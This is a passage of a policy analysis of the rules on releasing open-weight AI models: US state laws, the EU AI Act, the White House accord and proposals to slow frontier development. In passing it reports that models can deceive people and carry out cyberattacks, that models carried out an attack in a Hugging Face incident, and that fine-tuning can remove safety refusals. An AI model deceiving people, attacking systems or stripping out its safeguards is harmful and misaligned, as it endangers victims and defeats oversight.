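| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards could include special tests for open models if the companies choose to write them |
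| "Aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The directors can ask for changes before the next release |

By the first date, a company must have hired an auditor but need not have completed an audit. That date also came too late for Muse Spark Open, which Meta published 16 days after signing the accord and 11 weeks before the deadline. The auditor could still examine how Meta tested that model. This would be a good first assignment because Meta could fix any weak tests before it releases the weights of a stronger model.

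The order of the dates is also slightly awkward, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor can use that month to learn how a company works, but it won't have an agreed standard to apply until the end of January.

Amazon, Thinking Machines and Reflection, all important open developers, haven't signed the accord. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open model on Raschka's ranking, two days before the December meeting. All three companies can publish their next models without an external auditor, and because of the August exemption, officials aren't asking for those models either.

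The administration may reconsider, since the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' deadline for minimum standards.

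## What do state and European laws require before an open release?

A developer of Meta's size has legal duties in California before it publishes a model's weights, and will have similar ones in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require it to publish documents, and no state official can stop a release because a model is dangerous. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance. How these laws apply depends largely on how much computing was used to train the model. Muse Spark Open probably falls well below the American threshold and close to the European one.

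### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California nearly adopted a much stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. Under an early draft, anyone planning to train a very large model would first have needed the ability to shut it down completely. This requirement would have applied until the developer could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous ability, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes made after training.

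Both parts were hard for an open developer. It couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers, and to avoid the shutdown duty it had to predict what strangers would do with the weights.

Legislators softened both provisions. Under a later draft in the California Legislature, developers had to "provide reasonable assurance" instead of excluding the possibility. A California State Assembly committee then proposed removing this exemption from the duties. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required "reasonable care" and limited the shutdown requirement to training and to copies "controlled by a developer". Under this version, Meta could have published weights without keeping the ability to shut down downloaded copies.

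The bill still required developers to account for modified copies of their models. Before a release, a developer had to consider whether the model or its derivatives could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, it couldn't release the model. The bill also required a test procedure that covered later changes, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. An open developer would probably have needed a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss a year later.

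Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model and took on the duties. For smaller changes, the bill, read literally, counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have left out almost every altered copy on the internet. This looks like a drafting mistake, given what the bill required developers to test.

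Meta opposed SB 1047, telling the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that companies couldn't publish their models without taking on unacceptable legal risk, so the bill would discourage open releases. Amending the shutdown duty didn't resolve this objection, because a court would judge "reasonable care" afterwards, and an open developer couldn't correct a mistake in the meantime. But the bill excluded harm to which the model hadn't materially contributed and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The blogger thezvi went through the whole bill and concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that it was the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get.

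The bill would also have required annual independent audits and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction to stop a release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### What California requires now

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models or to have them audited, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models.

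California's SB 53 covers open-weight releases, although it never mentions open weights. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and releasing weights for download allows all four. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can have a model audited without triggering the duties that come with a release.

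This law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. Before or when it deploys such a model, the developer must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card with this information satisfies the requirement.

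Meta therefore couldn't release a covered model's weights a few weeks before publishing the risk results. But its summaries of those results can be short, and it may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

SB 53's more demanding requirement is that a large developer follow its own scaling framework. Meta's April framework commits the company to fine-tuning a model for dangerous work before an open release, so skipping that step for a covered model would break the law. Meta could still change the framework, and it would have 30 days after a major change to publish the new version with a justification. In that time, it could drop a test, release the weights and explain the decision afterwards.

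SB 53 also limits the argument that a model adds little marginal risk. When assessing risk, a developer may leave out information that people can get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook or a website. But it can't dismiss a risk simply because another model, such as Kimi K3, would give the same answer.

After release, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Meta can look for such incidents in its own services, but it would have to learn about those involving downloaded copies from the police, a victim or a newspaper.

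The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is far less than it costs to train a frontier model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in 2025. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and the version they agreed on in March 2026 is close to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the independent audits in earlier drafts were also dropped.

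The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing threshold and definition of "deploy", and requires the same report before or at release. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, which would be hard for an open developer to avoid, since anyone in the state can run a copy.

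From January 2027, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that doesn't file it risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The filing isn't a licence, because an official who thinks the model is dangerous can't refuse it on that ground. The new state office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so it might ask for more information about open releases.

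Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It also takes effect in January 2027 and requires a report at release and a disclosure statement much like New York's. The audits start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents, but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish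 a redacted copy. Failing to have an audit can cost the developer $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

These conditions are better than those outside testers of AI models have usually had. Apollo and METR depended on what a company chose to give them, whereas the Illinois auditor has a legal right to the documents and the public can see a report.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The White House accord describes a similar job, but this one is backed by a penalty. The audit is annual and isn't tied to release dates, so Meta could publish a model's weights in February and not learn until December that its tests had been inadequate.

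### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on who is qualified to audit AI, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework under which approved organisations can assess AI models.

The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first of these organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An analysis written for the California State Assembly before the bill passed describes two kinds of audit an organisation can do, one checking whether a model complies with state law and the other assessing it against an advanced safety standard.

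Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents it as a response to the federal government's failure to act. Both laws regulate auditors. They don't appear to require Meta to commission an audit before a release, or to let a certified organisation block the release. They could still matter for open weights, because the people who write an advanced safety standard could make fine-tuning the model for harmful uses part of the assessment.

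Certification won't remove the auditors' dependence on the companies. The same article reports that METR used access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model METR used belonged to the same family as those that had carried out the attack. A certified auditor with a modest budget would have trouble paying for that much access.

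### The European exemption for open models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives every developer of a general-purpose model four main duties. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is excused from the first two duties if it also publishes the model's weights and information about its architecture and use.

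The reasoning is sensible enough, because people who can download a model and read about its design already have much of what the documentation would contain. They don't have the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary are still compulsory.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", roughly meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that frontier releases fall into this category. Publicly describing a model's architecture does not stop someone from using the model to make a weapon, so the reasoning behind the exemption no longer applies.

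The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this level or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite the computing used. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

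Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act's introductory text calls for evaluation especially before the model first goes on the market. It allows internal or independent testing, so a company can do all of it with its own staff.

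### Does Muse Spark Open reach the thresholds?

Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, every trillion training tokens took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The table applies this rate to several amounts of training data, which are assumptions, not figures from Meta.

| Training tokens | Estimated operations | European threshold, 10²⁵ | State threshold, 10²⁶ |
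|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | Below | Below |
| 40 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Just above | Below |
| 100 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 400 trillion | 10.1 × 10²⁵ | Above | Just above |

Meta trained its two Llama 4 models on about 22 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. If it used a similar amount for Muse Spark Open, the first stage of training alone would have used between half the computing set by the European threshold and slightly more than the threshold. Computing used for post-training and for generating training data also counts. If those together used as much as the first stage, the model would reach the threshold even with 20 trillion tokens. Muse Spark Open therefore probably counts as a systemic-risk model in Europe, though nobody can be sure from these numbers.

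The most capable model Meta has opened probably doesn't count as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. To qualify, Meta would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens or do an extraordinary amount of post-training. If this is right, the state duties to report at release don't apply to the model, even though Meta easily passes the revenue test.

The same is probably true of stronger open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token and would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Meta's older Llama 3.1, which used all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is perhaps more than Muse Spark Open took, although Muse Spark Open is a far better model, so training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do.

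In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. It could suggest a lower computing threshold or a test of models' abilities, but the legislature would have to enact the change.

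Muse Wonder is larger and may exceed California's threshold, in which case the state required Meta to issue a report when it released the model. Meta would also have to issue one if it released the weights of a substantially modified version.

The licence matters in Europe as well. It seems doubtful that Muse Spark Open fits the Act's exemption for open-source models, even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ operations, though Kitson (2026) suggests that it does in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute a model without payment. A licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial agreement, and the Muse Model License has such a clause for large businesses. The small Muse Glimmer, released under Apache 2.0, has a much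 better claim to the exemption.

So Meta's position in Europe, much of it inferred, looks like this:

| Question | Muse Spark Open | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the licence qualify as free and open-source? | Probably not | Inferred from the revenue clause and the Commission's guidelines |
| Did training exceed 10²⁵ operations? | Probably | Estimated from the active parameters and Meta's earlier models |
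| Do the four duties in Article 53 apply? | Yes, unless the licence qualifies and there is no systemic risk | Follows from the first two answers |
| Do the duties in Article 55 apply? | Probably | Depends on the computing, or on a decision by the Commission |

### Who is responsible for a modified copy?

American state laws on frontier AI would probably not apply to a company that downloads Muse Spark Open, fine-tunes it on medical research and publishes the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms which only host, license or build on other people's models aren't frontier developers in New York. The definition in New York and California refers to the computing a person has used, so someone who adds a little training to a very large model doesn't seem to become responsible for the whole model.

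The original developer doesn't have to publish a new report about someone else's modified version either. If that version caused a catastrophe, the developer might have to report the incident when it found out. Hochul's statement on signing the RAISE Act, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated party had modified the model. That allowance isn't in the reporting rules of the amended act, but the act lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

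The European Commission's guidelines treat a downstream developer as the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The developer's duties then cover only the modification. Altering a model's behaviour takes far less training than this threshold. For an original that took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study had a million dollars, which buys about 5 × 10²³ operations at $3 per chip per hour, if each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second. An attacker could spend six times as much and still stay below the threshold.

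The gap matters more for honest companies than for criminals, who wouldn't comply anyway. A company like the biotechnology start-up METR had in mind might make a model much better at biology and publish the weights without any duty to test them for systemic risk. A lower threshold for the amount of training would cover that company, but also thousands of people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes. A rule based on the subject of the training might work better, although officials would find it harder to apply.

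A developer can also try to keep its model out of Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to the models from people and companies based in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the European market and another company puts the model into a product sold there, the second company becomes responsible for the model. Europeans can access Muse Spark Open, since Kitson reports that the Dutch company Nebius hosts it.

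### What the Code of Practice asks, and why Meta refused

The Act's duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice describing one way to fulfil them. Its safety chapter is the most detailed official guidance in Europe on releasing a powerful open model.

A company that signs must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before putting it on the market, and it can't go ahead if they aren't. Its safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how it plans to release the model. For an open release, this should rule out a safety case that relies on filters or on refusals that people can train away in a few hours. The company must also report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, normally before the release.

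The Code also calls for independent external evaluators. A signatory can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Because so few qualified evaluators are available, the second exception may apply often.

The Code's duty to protect a model from theft ends when the developer publishes its weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one people can already download.

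Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-weight developer Mistral signed the Code, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about it going beyond the Act, because the Act's articles don't expressly require outside evaluators. But the Act does require developers to reduce systemic risks, and it's hard to see how an open developer could do that with safeguards that fail after fine-tuning. Mistral's signature suggests that a company can accept the Code and still publish weights.

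Article 55 still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. Meta has to show the Commission that it complies by other means, and it can expect more questions than a company that signed. The main loss for outsiders is that they can't hold Meta to the Code's requirement for independent evaluators.

### Can the Commission stop a release?

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Meta published Muse Spark Open about ten weeks later.

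The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $5 billion, roughly 5,000 times California's largest penalty for one violation.

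Kitson writes that the European Commission can also require assessments before a release. The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to carry out their own assessments, but once they have done so, they can publish without approval.

If the Commission ordered Meta to withdraw an open model, the large cloud companies would probably stop offering it in Europe, but people who already had a copy would keep it.

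If a developer releases a hosted version of a model before offering the download, the Commission has a better chance of restricting the download in time, because officials can examine the hosted version first.

The federal exemption for open-weight models applies only to a voluntary programme, so it doesn't cancel a company's duties under state or European law.

| Law | Are open weights covered? | Duty before release | Independent examiner | Power to stop a release |
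|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, including the risk from modified copies | Test the model and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Annual audit | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report before or at release | Not required, but the report must state any involvement | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report before or at release, and file a disclosure statement | Not required, but the report must state any involvement | None on safety grounds |
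| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report before or at release, and file a disclosure statement | Annual audit from 2028, not tied to a release | None on safety grounds |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | An approved organisation could assess them | None apparent | Sets standards for auditors | None apparent |
| EU AI Act, no systemic risk | Yes, with fewer duties under a free and open licence | Copyright policy and summary of training data, plus documentation if the licence doesn't qualify | Not required | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules |
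| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes, whatever the licence | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks | Optional under the Act, expected under the Code | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it, usually after release |

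## Why are open-weight developers hard to bind to a slowdown?

California, New York and the EU regulate open releases one model at a time. In the summer and autumn of 2026, people at the leading AI companies proposed going further by slowing the development of all the most advanced models. The best-known supporters run companies that mainly sell closed models. If only those companies slow down, open-weight developers could catch up with or overtake them, and nobody could take back what the open developers published in the meantime.

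### What the proposals involve

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later gave the total as 1,324 and named Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. They worry that AI will soon automate much of the research that produces better AI, and that competition will keep companies from slowing down when they should. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown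 and did not ask for an immediate one.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

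Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders from groups such as METR who would have much the same access to a company as its employees. They would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

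He also wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Competition law could forbid such an agreement, so the companies would need the government's help. Finally, he wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

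In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from completely taking over their own improvement. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Where open weights fit in

The request in "Pacing the Frontier" concerns the frontier of automated AI development and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. According to "Dario Amodei's AI Cartel" in *The American Conservative*, Amodei's September essay doesn't mention open-source models.

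In a July post on Anthropic's website, he had called for mandatory tests of open and closed models. He opposed a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them.

In a post on X that appears to be his, archived by The Code, he said Anthropic would like pacing to slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He said this would help challengers, including open-weight ones. Under this version, most open developers wouldn't have to slow down at first.

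This partly answers critics who see the plan as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from competition. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel and argues that only rich, established companies could bear the burden. The magazine reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A small open-weight developer couldn't pay anything close to that, although it would presumably need far fewer evaluators.

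Embedded evaluators would suit an open-weight developer quite well until release. At Meta, they could check that the company had tested a model by fine-tuning it for harm, and report a skipped test while there was still time to object. After release, they could keep watching Meta, but not the people who had downloaded its weights.

Meta's position is unclear. Some of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" four days after the company became one of the first 25 signatories of the open letter supporting open-weight models. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that the two letters are compatible, since open models could be used throughout the economy while a few companies control the most powerful models. Meta's October releases closely resembled this arrangement.

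### Zuckerberg's answer

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all lead companies whose best models are closed. President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

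Mark Zuckerberg replied on X on 15 September that every lab is responsible for going only as fast as it can train safely, and has good reason to do so, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He thought users would reject AI agents that didn't follow their intentions and companies would be liable for any harm, so labs didn't need an agreement among themselves. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia also publishes open-weight models, took a similar view that week.

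In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Mathur (2026) reports that Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" as an example of self-regulation. Meta hadn't asked its competitors to wait. Zuckerberg also supported independent evaluators and said labs could make AI safer by using most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. He said Meta had already committed to this.

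Meta's delay is a counterexample to the claim that no company can risk slowing down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a growing consensus among AI leaders. Meta was behind the leading companies and waited anyway. But Zuckerberg didn't claim that Meta had slowed its training of new models, and outsiders can't tell what the delay fixed. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* describes the delayed product as the Muse AI agent, so the decision was probably about a hosted service.

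Zuckerberg's argument about incentives is weaker for open weights. Someone who downloads a model to write ransomware wants it to follow instructions, and the victim never chose the model. It may also be hard to hold Meta liable for harm caused by a copy that someone else has altered. A company can still delay an open release, as Zuckerberg recommends, but only if it recognises the problem before publishing the weights. Meta published Muse Spark Open exactly one month after his post.

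### A six-month pause

In this hypothetical example, the closed developers stop improving their models for six months. The open developers start four months behind, about the lag Epoch AI measured for general ability. The table shows the open developers' position relative to the best closed model, in months of normal progress.

| What the open developers do | Start | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
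|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 4 behind | 2 behind | Level | 2 ahead |
| Continue at half speed | 4 behind | 3 behind | 2 behind | 1 behind |
| Continue at full speed until level, then at half speed | 4 behind | 2 behind | Level | 1 ahead |

Open-weight developers might slow down if closed developers do, because many of them are suspected of training on closed models' outputs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this argument to defend a slowdown that covers only American companies, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

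But a pause in training doesn't take the existing closed models off the market. Open developers could keep collecting answers from Claude or ChatGPT, which would stay useful until their own models were about as good. After that, they would have to do more of the work themselves. This makes the last row more plausible than the middle one for developers who depend on distillation. For developers who already do most of their own research, the top row is closer to the truth.

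The starting gap matters as much as how fast open models improve during a pause. In hacking, they may be as much as seven months behind, so they could still be a month behind after a six-month pause, even if they kept improving at full speed. Anthropic estimates in its paper on AI leadership in 2028 that stricter chip controls and action against distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With a 12-month lead, the closed developers could pause for six months and still be six months ahead.

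That explains why Amodei combines a slowdown with measures against Chinese competitors. The New Indian Express criticises him for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims can be consistent, because a company with a longer lead can pause for longer without being overtaken. But Chinese officials may be reluctant to accept an agreement on that basis.

Amodei wants a slower pace, which is less drastic than a pause. If closed developers worked at half speed and open developers at full speed, a four-month gap between them would shrink to one month after six months and close after eight. If the slower frontier also halved the open developers' speed, the gap in ability would stay the same and the whole field would slow down.

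Closed models' lead over open ones also matters for safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that if the big companies learned to control their models, uncontrolled open models would be a limited threat because the closed ones would be about six months more advanced. A pause by the closed developers could use up that lead. It could still be worthwhile if they used the time to learn how to control their models and shared their methods. But open developers would have to adopt those methods, and other people could undo the results with further training.

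### Which difficulties come from openness?

Many objections to binding Moonshot to a slowdown would apply equally if it kept its weights secret. The table compares different kinds of company to separate the effect of openness from the effects of competition and nationality.

| Developer | Can it withdraw its newest model? | Does it gain ground if the leaders stop? | Does US law bind it directly? |
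|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: American, closed | Yes | No, it is one of the leaders | Yes |
| Amazon with Ergo: American, open | Only from its own services | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot: Chinese, open | Only from its own services | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company that keeps its weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the reasons about withdrawal depend on the weights being open. Amodei made a related point in July, writing that the most dangerous model might be one a Chinese company trained in secret for the army and security services. A slowdown agreement would have great trouble binding that company, even though nobody could download its model.

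### Copies and the people who modify them

A government can interrupt the use of a closed model. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company dealt with export controls. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that two members of Congress have proposed a FRONTIER Act with an emergency shutdown authority. The government might use that authority to stop American companies from hosting an open model, but copies on private machines would keep running.

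This weakness is serious in an emergency but matters less in a slowdown, which is meant to control how quickly new models improve. A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, so a developer could honour a slowdown while people kept using its old models.

Other people can improve open-weight models after release, and a developer's promise to slow down wouldn't bind them. If Meta made such a promise, a start-up could still continue to train Muse Spark Open. Most downstream developers have too little money to turn it into something like Muse Wonder, but they could more easily afford extra training in a narrow field such as virology. A slowdown might therefore hold for general ability while modified models continued to improve in such fields.

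Downstream users would also complicate an AI Futures Project proposal to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Auditors would enforce the rule by checking what each company's AI systems were doing. Someone the auditors didn't cover could use a new open model roughly as good as a closed model from four months earlier, giving them an AI research assistant about five months more advanced than the one Anthropic was allowed to use. They wouldn't necessarily make faster progress, because Anthropic would have far more computing power. But even if the law applied to everyone, auditors might have no practical way to find all the people breaking it.

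Liability can apply to people who never signed an agreement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages of the November essay in which Amodei says he wants AI companies to pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. This could deter an identifiable business from publishing a dangerous modification, but it would do little to deter someone using an anonymous account.

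### Why one release can be enough

Suppose ten developers can each build a model above some agreed limit, and each is 95% likely to keep a promise not to publish its weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep the promise is only about 60%, and if even one breaks it, everyone can get that developer's model.

An agreement to slow down can survive a breach more easily if all the developers are closed. If one of ten companies secretly trains too fast, the other nine are still going slowly, and the government can order the tenth to withdraw its product. The breach still puts pressure on the nine, because they may lose customers. If the tenth publishes its weights, the nine also lose much of the safety benefit of their own restraint, and any competitor can continue training from those weights.

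Whether openness causes this problem depends on what the developer publishes. A new open model that is no more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't undermine anyone's restraint. Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. That seems right, but a law could restrict only models above a set level of danger and leave nearly all open models alone.

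### Followers have a reason to refuse

Companies that are behind may lose more from a pause than the leaders do. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a six-month pause, perhaps at a good profit because it wouldn't have to train a successor. An open-weight developer has fewer ways to profit from an old model when anyone can host it and a better one may be available for free.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled this kind of race, according to The New Indian Express. Their two players differ in ability and weigh the advantage of winning against the harm of losing control of AI, without being sure that the prize exists. Depending on the values used, both players pause, both race, or both would like to pause but don't trust each other. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to take advantage.

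In their model, this last case ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Cutting its supply of chips could slow it down, which is why chip controls help in the six-month example, but it wouldn't make the follower more afraid or give it a reason to stop. The newspaper notes that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. If the model is right, sharing information may have deserved more space.

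A follower that keeps its weights secret has the same incentives as an open-weight one, so the problem comes from competition. Anthropic's preferred solution is to exempt followers from the slowdown, which gives them little reason to object. But in the example where open developers continue at full speed, they are no longer followers after month four. The exemption would need a fixed ceiling that applied to every developer who reached it, or the slowdown would only change which developers lead.

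Some ways of slowing AI development would be harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave less for building the next model. Meta could manage this because it has billions of users, and Zuckerberg has made a similar promise to put most of its computing power into serving people. A smaller company that gives its weights away may have few customers of its own, because other companies run its models, and would then have to leave chips idle to comply. Regulators could count the computing power that hosts use to run a company's models toward its requirement, if the hosts kept reliable records.

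### What might China accept?

American law can't compel Moonshot to delay a release, but the Chinese government may be able to. It would have to instruct a fairly small number of companies, which is much easier than finding copies of a model after people have downloaded them. Getting Beijing to agree is a diplomatic problem that arises because the developers are Chinese, and openness makes it more urgent because people everywhere can use the models.

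The early reaction to Amodei's essay wasn't encouraging. In a passage Alberto quotes, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper was objecting to the slowdown and to American controls, and the quoted passage doesn't discuss limits on open releases.

Chinese developers have accepted some limits without an international agreement. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and employees of Z.AI helped write the framework that recommends a larger safety margin for open models. Neither step prevents a company from publishing its weights, so neither shows that Moonshot or Z.AI would agree to withhold a model or slow down.

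Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because China would also suffer from a pandemic. A joint rule covering only models that can help make such weapons would restrict Chinese companies much less than a general slowdown. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help persuade the Chinese side that the danger is real.

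### Would an agreement be easier to enforce than it seems?

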